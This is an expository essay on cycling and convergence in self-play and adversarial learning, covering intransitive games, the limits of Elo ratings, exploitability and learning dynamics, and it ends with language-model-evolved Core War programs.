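Rock-paper-scissors is a familiar example. Suppose a self-play run starts with an agent that always plays rock. Training finds an agent that beats it by always playing paper, then one that beats paper with scissors, then one that beats scissors with rock. Each new champion beats its predecessor in every game, yet the fourth is the same as the first. The mistake was to assume that beating the latest champion means beating the earlier ones too. The proposer and the test both worked as intended.

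The *disc game* is a smoother version. An agent is a point in a disc, with coordinates (*v*₁, *v*₂), and

*φ*(*v*, *w*) = *v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁.

This equals the product of the two agents' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from *v* anticlockwise to *w*. An agent therefore beats any opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to any opponent less than half a turn clockwise. An agent twice as far from the centre wins and loses by twice as much, and an agent at the centre ties with everyone.

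The best reply to any opponent is on the rim, a quarter turn clockwise from that opponent. If the first champion is at twelve o'clock and each later champion is the best reply to the one before, the next three are at three, six and nine o'clock, and the fifth is back at twelve. The champion at nine o'clock beats the one at six by the largest possible margin, but loses to the one at twelve by the same margin.

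Slower progress makes the cycle harder to notice. If each champion is only 10 degrees clockwise of the last, the first eighteen form a perfect ranking in which each beats all of its predecessors. The nineteenth ties with the first, and the twentieth loses to it. In *On the Limitations of Elo*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) prove more generally that, apart from borderline cases, the players in a disc game all belong to one cycle if the shape they enclose contains the centre, and form a perfect ranking if it doesn't. Adding a single agent can therefore turn a transitive contest into a cyclic one without any change to the rules.

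Most games are mixed, and they can have a cyclic part even when every player beats all those rated below it. Suppose A scores 20 percentage points above even against B, B scores 20 above even against C, and A scores 10 above even against C. Each player's rating is its average margin over all three players, counting zero for a match against itself, so A is rated 10, B 0 and C −10.

| Match | Margin | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
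|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| B against C | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A against C | 10 | 20 | −10 |

The remainder is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 10 points. Here this cycle only narrows A's lead over C. If each margin in the cycle were 30 points instead of 10, the ratings would not change, but C would beat A despite having the lowest rating of the three.

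### What an even score can hide

Suppose that two programs train against each other and their current versions each win about half the games. They may both be improving at the same rate, going round in a circle or not changing at all. The difference shows only when the current version of one program plays old versions of the other, as in these three invented histories:

| Opponent's age | Escalation | Cycling | Stagnation |
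|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 generations | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 20 generations | 90% | 25% | 50% |
| 30 generations | 96% | 50% | 50% |

In the escalating history, a program's odds of beating an opponent triple for every ten generations of the opponent's age. In the cycling history, both programs switch from rock to paper to scissors every ten generations, and the better choice wins three games in four. A log of current matches contains only the top row. A self-play log contains even less information, because a program playing an exact copy of itself wins half the points whatever it has learned.

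In *Tracking the Red Queen*, Cliff and Miller (1995) proposed a way to obtain the other rows in computer simulations. The best individual of each generation plays the best opponents of earlier generations, similar to the time-shift tests on bacteria and phages.

How far back the archive must go depends on the length of the cycle, which nobody knows in advance. In the table, results against opponents ten generations old look the same under escalation and cycling. In the disc game with 10-degree steps, if the archive held only the last seventeen champions, each new champion would beat every opponent in it, forever. Keeping every champion takes a lot of computation, since the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of generations.

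Success against old opponents is also a limited kind of progress. Researchers who study co-evolution distinguish historical progress, which is improvement against past opponents, from global progress, which is improvement against opponents the system has never met. Training may have shaped an agent to beat its own ancestors in particular, so a test of global progress needs opponents that played no part in training. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test of a program for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. The trained program played people through a small application on the messaging service WeChat and won 99.41 percent of its games, which is strong evidence that it can beat people who play Xiangqi there. But when Li and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat it, that opponent won 8.41 percent of the games.

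Any fixed set of test opponents also becomes uninformative once a system beats all of them easily. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) try to address this by keeping one "marker" opponent as a reference and replacing it only when certain criteria are met. Each candidate's score combines its result against the marker with its average against current opponents. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the same evolutionary method ended about 170 times as far from the equilibrium without a marker as with one, on a standard measure of the distance between mixtures. With 1,000 strategies, it ended only about 6 percent farther away. A marker can make scores easier to compare over time, but each replacement changes the scale.

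Another approach is to compare whole populations, with each side free to choose its best mixture of agents. Balduzzi and colleagues show that adding agents never makes a population worse on this measure. In the rock-paper-scissors run, {rock, paper} beats {rock} by a full point per game, and {rock, paper, scissors} beats {rock, paper} by a third of a point. Adding the second rock brings no further gain, which shows that the run has cycled. The comparison also shows that the run produced something useful, but only for someone who kept the old champions.

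Balduzzi and colleagues found a hint of this in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide a budget among several areas and whoever allocates more to an area wins it. Self-play did worse than three methods that kept populations of agents when only its final agent counted, but slightly better than two of them when every agent it had produced counted. In a second allocation game, it did worst either way.

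### How ratings go wrong

Elo ratings put agents from different periods on one scale, which is valid only if the game is transitive.

Suppose the better choice in rock-paper-scissors wins three games in four, and each champion plays only its predecessor. Odds of three to one correspond to a difference of 191 Elo points, so each champion is rated 191 points above the last. The fourth champion is rated about 570 points above the first, which implies that it should win 96 percent of their games. It actually wins half, because both play rock. Each further cycle of three rounds adds another 570 points to the rating.

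A thin chain of matches is only part of the problem. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever the true odds do not fit a single scale, the final ratings depend on who plays whom. If rock, paper and scissors all meet equally often, their ratings end up equal. If rock and paper both play scissors but never each other, rock ends up about 380 points above paper, although paper would win three quarters of their games.

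Any fixed schedule that connects all the players still has exactly one set of ratings at which no further change is expected, so ratings can look settled but be misleading. If organisers pair players by current rating, as they often do to get close matches, the ratings may never settle.

Elo can rank players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. In an example based on one by Bertrand and colleagues, player 1 beats each of the others in 55 percent of games, and player 2 beats player 3 in 95 percent. Player 1 is the best in the sense that it beats everyone more often than not. But if each pair plays 100 games, Elo ranks player 2 first, because its 95 wins against player 3 bring its total to 140, compared with 110 for player 1.

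Adding copies of an agent can change the ratings too. If a second scissors agent joins the rock-paper-scissors league, rock rises to the top even though it hasn't changed, because it now has two opponents it usually beats and one it usually loses to. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that such clones can quickly make predictions from Elo ratings worse. The paper also notes that researchers have found violations of transitivity among Go programs and in human chess, the game Elo designed the system for.

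The same weakness affects public rankings of language models, in which users submit prompts and compare the answers. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) argue that Elo-based rankings are sensitive to redundant data and can reinforce its biases, whether accidental or deliberate. They propose treating evaluation as a three-player game and using solutions to that game that duplicates do not affect. This makes a ranking harder to distort with copies, but the ranking still covers only the prompts and models that people have submitted.

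### Spinning tops

Czarnecki and colleagues argue that the games people actually play have a more favourable structure than endless cycling, even without a single scale of strength. They picture the strategies of a game as a spinning top, where height is general strength and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of similar strength. The top is widest in the middle, where many styles beat one another. It is narrow at the upper end, where few effective styles remain, and at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything.

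The middle can be very wide. Early in a long game, two programs can use their moves to send each other code numbers, look up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. Half a Go board has room to send about 1,000 bits this way, so Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. These strategies are weak and no human would play them, but a training algorithm that accepts anything that beats its current opponents might adopt them.

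To look for the whole shape, they sampled roughly 1,000 agents for each of several games. Most came from search programs with different search depths and random seeds, and some tried to lose. They then found the Nash equilibrium among the agents, removed the agents it used, and repeated this with the rest until none were left. The number of agents removed at each stage measures the width of the spinning top at that height. All the real-world games they examined had the predicted shape.

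A learning experiment on the same games started with a population of the weakest agents. At each step, the weakest agent that beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Small populations got stuck in cycles. Above a critical size, which varied from game to game, the population reached the strongest agents in almost every case. No population size prevented cycling in the disc game, while a single agent was enough in a purely transitive game.

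There is some reason to expect convergence, because a system that gets past the middle skill levels, where cycles are most common, has fewer cycles left to get stuck in. It may get past them by keeping enough varied opponents or by starting with good human play.

However, this evidence comes from only 1,000 agents, a tiny sample when even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 distinct strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a uniform sample. They also varied the agents' strength by changing search depth, so the upper end may look narrow partly because deep searchers resemble one another.

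Li and colleagues found a similar shape in more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi between humans, where cycling was greatest among players with middling ratings. When their data had no games between two rating groups, they filled in the result that Elo predicts. Elo's predictions are always transitive, so this could make the cycles look smaller than they are.

They also report a cycle among three successive versions of a self-play program, called black, red and blue. Black beat red with probability 0.62, red beat blue with 0.54, and blue beat black with 0.63. (Their text misnames the winner of the last pairing, but only this reading forms a cycle.) Each pair played at least 100 games. If the number was close to 100, red's 54 percent could easily be chance between equal players, so this cycle is uncertain.

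A larger doubt is whether the spinning top applies outside games that people play for enjoyment. Czarnecki and colleagues explain the shape partly by players' interest in a sense of progress and a variety of styles, but nobody designed the contest between spammers and filters to be interesting. Colonel Blotto did not fit the pattern, because the number of strategies a player had to mix kept growing at higher levels of play. The filter that has to choose between text and pictures faces a small Blotto problem. Convergence at the top is therefore more likely in chess than in a contest over where to put limited defences.

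### The best possible opponent

Whatever the shape of the game, game theory lets us score an agent against the opponent that would do best against it, rather than against whichever opponent is present. This score depends only on the agent and the rules, so the objective is fixed again.

The standard measure is exploitability. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A-PSRO*, define it for a set of strategies, one per player, as the total amount that the players could gain if each switched to its best response while the others stayed put. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, a single strategy *π* has the score

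*V*(*π*) = the payoff of *π* against its best response.

This score is never above zero, and it is zero only if *π* is an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an agent that always plays rock scores −1, because its best opponent always plays paper. Playing rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time scores −0.25, and playing all three equally often scores 0. Hu and colleagues prove that from any strategy that is not an equilibrium, a small shift towards some single move improves the score, so the score has no local maximum short of equilibrium.

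In a small finite game, this fully answers the objection. Some single move is always a best response to a given strategy, so a computer can find one by checking every move. In some larger games, perfect play is available by other means. The program MoHex plays the board game Hex perfectly on boards up to nine by nine, and *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) uses it as the zero point for Elo ratings. Each agent's rating therefore measures how far it is from perfect play, not only how it compares with other imperfect agents. The equilibrium is a fixed target, although ordinary training may not reach it.

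In large games, a fixed target still exists, but nobody can measure exactly how far an agent is from it. Li and colleagues call an exact calculation of exploitability "nearly infeasible" for games of this size, so they estimated it by the win rate of the program they had trained to beat JiangJun. A similar attacker won 25.53 percent of its games against a more standard self-play program, about three times the rate against JiangJun. The comparison favours JiangJun, but a better attacker might win more often against either program, so a low estimate can mean that the agent is strong or that the search for its weaknesses was poor.

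New strategies cause a different problem. If the earlier filter, which can inspect either text or pictures, inspects each half the time, spammers can get no more than half their messages through, so its exploitability is zero. If spammers then learn to put their message in an audio file, which the filter never inspects, every message gets through. Even if the filter learns to inspect audio, it can still check only one format per message, so the best it can do is inspect each format a third of the time and let two thirds of the spam through. The filter's score of zero was correct for the game without audio. Adding audio made the filter exploitable and moved the equilibrium from half the spam delivered to two thirds.

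The game might have a fixed equilibrium if it is defined from the start to include audio spam and every other trick that anyone will ever invent, but no one could list the strategies needed to find it. Balduzzi and colleagues describe equilibria over all possible agents as computationally intractable, so they work with equilibria among the agents they already have. They point out that an agent that looks beaten may belong to a cycle whose other members have not appeared yet. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was the best strategy and rock was obsolete.

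Even a known equilibrium may be less than the designer wants. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees only that an agent will do no worse than tie on average. The agent at the centre of the disc game is at equilibrium and never beats anyone. Balduzzi and colleagues note that if every player in a game could force a tie, finding an equilibrium would be trivial, but there might still be many strategies and counter-strategies worth learning. A company that sells a chess program probably wants it to beat weak players, not just avoid losing to perfect ones.

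### Stopping at a score

A rule that stops an open-ended loop at a set score does not ensure lasting progress. The self-play runs above would satisfy several such rules without making any.

- "Stop when the new agent beats the old one in 75 percent of games" ends the rock-paper-scissors run after one round.
- "Stop when the Elo rating is 2,000 points above the start" ends it after eleven rounds, when it has gone round the circle more than three times.
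- "Stop when the agent beats each of the last ten champions" ends the disc run at the eleventh champion. It would have ended it just as readily at any later one.

A rule based on exploitability is sound if the strategies are known and the calculation is exact. Otherwise its result depends on how hard someone searched for a better opponent, and when. With no change to its code, the filter in the last example could have met a target of zero exploitability on Monday and let through every audio message on Tuesday.

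Engineers can make such a rule precise by specifying the opponents and the effort spent on finding new ones. For example, they could require an agent to win 90 percent of its games against 200 archived opponents and to lose no more than one game in ten to any attacker trained with a stated amount of computing power. Anyone with the same opponents and computing power could check the result. But the result applies only to those opponents and to attackers of that strength, so if real opponents keep adapting, the engineers will have to repeat the test with new ones.

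## Do learning systems reach the equilibrium that game theory describes?

A spammer and a filter are at equilibrium when each divides its effort evenly between text and pictures, and anyone with the table of outcomes can work this out in a few lines. Learners without the table have to find the equilibrium by adjusting to each other, and some of the most natural ways of adjusting take them further from it at every step.

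### Two players and one product

Let *x* be the amount by which the spammer's share of text exceeds one half, and *y* the amount by which the filter's share of text inspections exceeds one half. The share of spam delivered is then

½ − 2*xy*.

The spammer's objective is to minimize the product *xy*, and the filter's is to maximize it. The equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0.

Suppose for now that *x* and *y* can take any value. In a gradient step, each player moves its own number in the direction that helps it, by an amount proportional to how much a small move would help. The product changes with *x* at the rate *y*, and with *y* at the rate *x*. If both players move at once, *x* becomes *x* − *ηy* and *y* becomes *y* + *ηx*, where *η* is the step size. The squared distance from equilibrium is now

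(*x* − *ηy*)² + (*y* + *ηx*)² = (1 + *η*²)(*x*² + *y*²),

because the terms −2*ηxy* and +2*ηxy* cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + *η*²), wherever the players are. With *η* = 0.1 the distance grows 1.64 times in 100 steps and 145 times in 1,000. A spammer and a filter that started one percentage point from equilibrium would reach the edge, where one of them uses a single format all the time, in about 800 steps.

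In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) use the same example to explain why generative adversarial networks are hard to train. In such a network, one neural network produces fake data, such as images, and another tries to tell the fake data from real data.

The distance grows because each step is straight and at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the players' current position, so it ends slightly further from the equilibrium. Shorter steps follow the circle more closely. In the continuous version, *dx/dt* = −*y* and *dy/dt* = *x*, so *x*² + *y*² changes at the rate −2*xy* + 2*xy* = 0 and the players circle forever. A thousand steps of size 0.1 cover as much time as ten thousand steps of size 0.01, but the larger steps multiply the distance by 145 and the smaller ones by only 1.65.

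In Richardson's arms race, an increase in arms on either side led the other side to arm more. Here a rise in *x* pushes *y* up, but a rise in *y* pushes *x* down. The response to a change in either variable therefore pushes that variable back the other way, so the players cycle instead of moving off in one direction.

Spammers and filters usually take turns, which prevents the outward spiral but does not make them converge to equilibrium. If *y* responds to the new value of *x*, the quantity *x*² + *y*² − *ηxy* stays constant, and the players move around an ellipse. With *η* = 0.1 and a start at *x* = 1, *y* = 0, their distance from equilibrium stays between 0.98 and 1.03. Taking turns is also the more common way to train generative adversarial networks, according to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021).

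### Multiplicative weights

Gradient steps can push a share below zero or above one, so they need a correction at the edges. Multiplicative weights, a learning rule that researchers have rediscovered many times, doesn't have this problem. It works as follows:

1. Give every option a weight, for example 1.
2. Use each option with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. After the round, work out what each option would have earned against the opponent's mixture.
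4. Multiply each option's weight by *e*^(*ε* × payoff), where *ε* is the step size, and return to step 2.

Suppose the spammer scores 1 for a delivered message and 0 for a blocked one, and the filter inspects text 70 percent of the time. The spammer then averages 0.3 with text and 0.7 with pictures. With *ε* = 0.5, the weights become 1.16 for text and 1.42 for pictures, and the share of text falls from 50 to 45 percent. If the filter does not change, it falls to 40 percent after another round.

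An option that has become rare recovers slowly, because each round multiplies its tiny weight by only a modest factor. With *ε* = 0.1 and the same scores, an option with odds of one to a thousand needs at least 69 rounds to return to even odds, and one with odds of one to a million needs 138. A player can therefore stick with a format long after the opponent has adapted to it.

In continuous time, multiplicative weights becomes the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection in which types that do better than average become more common. Results about these learners therefore also apply to simple models of hosts and parasites.

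### Orbits, extremes and chaos

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved that the circling in the *xy* example is typical of a large family of learners. At each moment, such a learner plays the mixture of options that would have earned the most so far after subtracting a penalty, which is usually smaller for mixtures spread over many options. Different penalties give different learning rules, including multiplicative weights and gradient steps.

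The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in continuous time that have an interior equilibrium, where both players use every option some of the time. From almost every starting point, the players' strategies return infinitely often to within any distance, however small, of where they began, even if the players use different penalties.

The proof first shows that a quantity similar to *x*² + *y*² stays constant, which keeps the players within a bounded region. It then shows that a cloud of possible starting points keeps the same volume as it moves, measured in accumulated payoffs rather than strategies, so it cannot shrink to a point. A theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 implies that such a system must keep returning to its earlier states.

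If the game has no interior equilibrium, meaning one in which the players use every option, they abandon the options that no equilibrium uses and circle among the rest. They settle completely only if the game has just one equilibrium and each player uses a single option in it.

Actual algorithms move in separate steps, which makes the problem worse. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that multiplicative weights moves away from interior equilibria and towards the boundary, where some option is almost never used. They found the same tendency in other rules of the family, and when step sizes shrink over time.

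Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, studied players who learn by gradient steps in zero-sum games with two options each. They proved that unless the players start at equilibrium, they eventually reach a point after which at least one of them uses a single option, rather than a mix, in every round. The players' strategies cycle around the equilibrium, and each cycle takes longer than the last, so four times as many rounds contain only about twice as many cycles. Late in such a game, an observer could see no change of strategy for a long time and wrongly conclude that play had settled.

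These results assume that players learn from each other's exact probabilities. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021) instead let players learn from the moves they see. Players who start at equilibrium then leave it, because chance makes one option look better than another. With fixed step sizes, two players who use multiplicative weights end up spending almost all their time on nearly pure strategies, even in games where equilibrium requires them to randomize.

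Small differences can also grow until prediction is impossible. In the *xy* example, the gap between two runs grows by the same formula as the distance from equilibrium, so two runs that start almost together are 145 times further apart after 1,000 steps. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) describes a stronger version for multiplicative weights in zero-sum games, where the volume of a set of starting points, again measured in accumulated payoffs, grows exponentially as long as the players are not too close to the boundary. Even a computer's rounding errors can eventually change a run's path.

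They draw two conclusions from this growth. The first, "unavoidability", is that for almost any region away from the boundary that one might call good, some runs that start inside it must leave. The second, "extremism", is that starting points arbitrarily close to equilibrium lead to a state in which each player concentrates almost entirely on one option. In rock-paper-scissors, the players repeatedly get stuck near such a state and then escape.

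The theorems cover only a *dense* set of starting points, meaning that every region contains some, but not necessarily that most starting points behave this way. (Fractions are dense among the numbers between 0 and 1, yet a number picked at random from that range is almost certainly not a fraction.) The proof of extremism also requires very small steps. If the filter game scores +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and "almost entirely" means 95 percent, the formula requires steps below about one billionth, far smaller than anyone would use. The outward drift does not depend on such small steps. Bailey and Piliouras simulated 5,000 gradient steps of size 0.15 in the same game and saw the players spiral outwards.

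Memory can destabilise even the continuous version. *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2023) studies players who choose their moves according to what happened in earlier rounds. In zero-sum games with two options and one round of memory, the equilibrium remains the same, but players who would have circled it without memory move away from it. The theory covers only these small games, but real spammers also remember what worked last time, so the result is a reason to doubt that more sophisticated opponents will settle more easily.

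### What happens on average

The same learners' strategies often do reach equilibrium when averaged over time. The proof uses *regret*, the difference between what the best single option would have earned over all rounds and what the player earned. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero.

Suppose two players in a zero-sum game have average regrets *r*₁ and *r*₂, and let *x̄* and *ȳ* be their average strategies. A fixed strategy earns as much per round against the opponent's whole sequence of play as it would against the opponent's average. The first player's best possible payoff against *ȳ* is therefore at most *r*₁ above what it actually earned per round. By the same reasoning, the lowest payoff to which the second player could hold *x̄* is at most *r*₂ below that amount. Therefore

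(best payoff against *ȳ*) − (worst payoff of *x̄*) ≤ *r*₁ + *r*₂.

The left-hand side is the exploitability of the two average strategies, and it goes to zero as the regrets do. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) credits this link between regret and convergence to 1999 work by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire.

Independent rivals have a selfish reason to learn this way, because a no-regret guarantee holds whatever the opponent does. A filter company that adopts a no-regret rule will, in the long run, do nearly as well as if it had picked the best single option from the start, even against a spammer who knows the rule.

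But the current strategies may be far from the average. A spammer who sends only text for one year and only pictures for the next has used each half the time, yet a filter that recognised the pattern could have blocked everything. If only the total amount of spam over many years matters, the average may be good enough. The average is much less reassuring if a single bad month can do lasting harm, such as when one phishing message gives an attacker access to a company's network.

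The average strategy is most useful to someone who trains both sides in a simulation, who can reproduce it by saving every version and picking one at random for each game. Averaging the weights of several neural networks does not in general produce a network that plays their average strategy. In a real contest, a spammer or filter company has to face its opponent with its current strategy.

Averaging also works only under some conditions. Gidel and colleagues show that in the *xy* example without limits on *x* and *y*, the players' averages converge if they take turns but spiral outwards if they move at once. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan and Iyengar, 2025) extends the advantage of taking turns to games in which the strategies are probabilities. If the equilibrium is interior and the players take turns with small constant steps,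 the error of the average falls in proportion to 1/*T* after *T* rounds. The paper's numerical results suggest that the error falls only in proportion to 1/√*T* when players move at once. At these rates, making the error ten times smaller takes ten times as many rounds if players take turns and a hundred times as many if they move at once.

The derivation also needs exactly two players with opposed interests. In other games, no-regret learning guarantees only a much weaker kind of equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite one consisting entirely of strategies that are always worse than some alternative. Spam as a whole is not zero-sum, so the guarantee applies at most to the contest over which messages get through.

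Many no-regret rules use steps that shrink over time. In the *xy* example, steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on limit the total growth in distance to a factor of about 1.9, though every step still increases it. So shrinking steps can stop the outward spiral and give good averages, but they do not make the current strategies of these plain learners converge. They also make a learner slower to react each year, which a filter company could accept only if it expected no new tricks.

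### Fictitious play

In the rock-paper-scissors run where each champion beat only the one before, a small change makes the players' average strategies converge. Each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has played so far, instead of to the opponent's latest strategy. George Brown proposed this method, called fictitious play, in 1951. The same year, Julia Robinson proved that the average strategies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options.

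The convergence can be very slow. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) uses Robinson's proof to show that the error after *t* rounds is at most proportional to *t*^(−1/(*m* + *n* − 2)), where *m* and *n* are the numbers of options the two players have. For rock-paper-scissors the exponent is −1/4, so halving this bound takes 16 times as many rounds. With ten options each, halving it takes about 262,000 times as many. Play often converges faster than the bound guarantees, but in rock-paper-scissors the average still spirals slowly toward the equilibrium, while the players repeat the same move for longer and longer stretches.

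Cloud and colleagues speed this up by having each player work out how the opponent would respond to the current average, then prepare for that response. In rock-paper-scissors, the error falls in proportion to 1/*t*, the fastest rate possible for any averaging method.

Fictitious play is useful for computing an equilibrium but works poorly against a real opponent, who can predict its next move from the record of past moves except when there is a tie. If a filter always inspects the format that has been more common so far, a spammer who keeps the same count can send the other format every time. The messages will be split evenly between text and pictures, yet the filter will have blocked none of them, whereas always inspecting the same format would have blocked half. Two independent rivals would therefore have good reason not to use fictitious play unless each could hide its method from the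 other.

### Looking one step ahead

For some learners, the current strategies converge to equilibrium, not only their average over time. Researchers call this last-iterate convergence.

In the *xy* example, the players converge to the equilibrium if each responds to where the opponent is about to be. The first player predicts that *y* will become *y* + *ηx* and uses that value in its own step, and the second player does the same with *x* − *ηy*. Gidel and colleagues show that each step now multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 − *η*² + *η*⁴, which is less than one whenever *η* is between 0 and 1. The table gives the distance for *η* = 0.1, starting at distance 1.

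| How the players move | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once, without looking ahead | 1.64 | 145 |
| Taking turns | 0.98 to 1.03 | 0.98 to 1.03 |
| Both at once, one looks ahead | 0.98 to 1.03 | 0.98 to 1.03 |
| Both at once, both look ahead | 0.61 | 0.007 |

If only one player looks ahead, it responds to the opponent's next position, as it would if it moved second. The players then circle forever, as they do when they take turns. They converge only if both look ahead, but in this example each has a reason to do so. Suppose both swing up to 40 percentage points either side of one half, with *η* = 0.1. If only the spammer looks ahead, about 50.8 percent of messages get through on average. The filter can remove this small advantage by looking ahead too, and then both converge.

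This incentive depends on each player knowing the other's current strategy and how the other learns. An *optimistic* learner does not need this knowledge. It assumes that the latest change in payoffs will continue, so it uses twice the current payoffs minus the previous ones. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that an optimistic version of multiplicative weights converges in zero-sum games. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) proves convergence for another method, provided that the equilibrium is unique, both players start by using all their options equally, and the step size is small enough.

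The optimistic version is better only in some games. Cheung and Piliouras found that the roles are reversed in coordination games, where both players receive the same payoff. There, the ordinary version contracts volume and the optimistic one becomes chaotic. Choosing between them reliably therefore requires knowing which kind of game is being played.

### Learning from limited feedback

Most of the learners discussed so far know what every option would have earned. A real spammer may learn only whether the messages it sent got through. Researchers call this *bandit feedback*, after a gambler at a row of slot machines who sees only the payout of the machine just played.

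Last-iterate convergence is still possible with so little information, but it is slower. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) builds on a method that Cai and colleagues published in 2025. An ordinary learning rule proposes a new strategy in each phase, and the player uses something close to the average of all the proposals so far. The player then estimates from the results how well its options are doing and passes the estimates back to the rule. Because the average converges, the player's current strategy does too.

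Apart from slowly growing factors, the error after *T* rounds is proportional to *T*^(−1/4), so reducing it to a hundredth of its size takes about a hundred million times as many rounds.

Learners converge much faster when they can see their opponent's moves. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* gives a rate of *t*^(−1/2) in this case, which cuts the hundred million rounds to ten thousand. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) gives a method whose convergence rate is the best possible in both the number of rounds and the number of options, up to logarithmic factors. Even with full information, the best attainable rate is still not fully understood, according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026).

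These advances make it harder to argue that learning rivals must cycle. However, both players have to use a suitable method, since a spammer who always sent text would keep the pair away from equilibrium whatever the filter did. The table of outcomes also has to stay the same for long enough. If spammers invent a new format every few hundred rounds, a guarantee that needs ten thousand rounds is of little use.

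### When one designer controls both sides

Both conditions are easy to meet when one team trains both players in a game with fixed rules. The best-known success is in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved it with a method based on reducing regret. Even a perfect opponent could win an average of less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from their program, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. A human could not detect so small an edge in a lifetime of play.

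Poker players hide their cards and have to bluff unpredictably, so this was a hard test of whether learning can find a mixed equilibrium. The result shows that the instability theorems apply to particular learning rules, not to zero-sum games in general. But the program's two sides were not independent rivals, and neither could add a new card to the game.

Generative adversarial networks also have a single designer. Gidel and colleagues trained such networks with averaging and a look-ahead step, and improved on an earlier method's image-quality scores by 4 to 6 percent. The gain is useful but does not show that the networks reached equilibrium. Neural networks lack the simple structure that the theorems need, and a game between them may have no equilibrium of the required kind.

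### Moving outwards without getting stronger

The distance in the *xy* example grows exponentially, as arms do in Richardson's unstable case. But *x* and *y* only describe how the players divide their effort. A spammer who moves from half text to all text has no new technique and has become easier to block. Throughout the outward spiral, the filter can still inspect only one format per message, and neither player gains any new ability.

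Strategies can also converge while capabilities and spending keep escalating. A spammer and a filter could keep their mixtures at exactly one half while both improve at everything else, the spammer by writing more convincing messages and the filter by getting better at detecting them.

Either side can become stronger only if something changes the table of outcomes, such as a new format or enough computing power to inspect two formats at once. The theorems describe what happens between such changes. Cycling might make the changes more frequent, because a player that keeps losing has a reason to look for something new, or rarer, if players spend their effort relearning old responses. In the experiments of Czarnecki and colleagues, small populations that got stuck in cycles never reached the strongest agents, so cycling kept the players weaker in that case.

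## What has happened when programs and models were trained against each other?

The convergence theorems assume a fixed table of outcomes. Rival programmers can keep changing that table, so researchers have to run the contests to learn how they turn out.

### Programs that fight over memory

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, short programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, which runs one instruction from each in turn. A warrior can overwrite anything in memory, including an opponent's code, and the aim is to be the last one running. The language can express any computation, so many strategies are possible, and warriors cannot affect a real machine.

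Kumar and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write warriors and suggest changes to them. In each round of their method, Digital Red Queen, a search tries many changes to find a warrior that does well in a battle against all the earlier champions. The best one becomes the next champion. The language model stays the same, so none of the improvement comes from the model getting better at writing or changing warriors.

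A battle between *N* warriors is worth *N* points, spread evenly over its length. The warriors still running at each moment share the points for that moment. If one of two warriors destroys the other halfway through, it scores 1.5 and the loser scores 0.5. The search sorts warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best warrior of each type. When Kumar and colleagues removed this sorting, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

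The baseline was a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. A warrior that the model wrote without any search beat only 1.7 percent of the human warriors on average. After evolution, 96.3 percent of the human warriors lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But each evolved warrior specialized in beating the one opponent it had evolved against, and a single one beat or tied only 27.9 percent of the human warriors on average.

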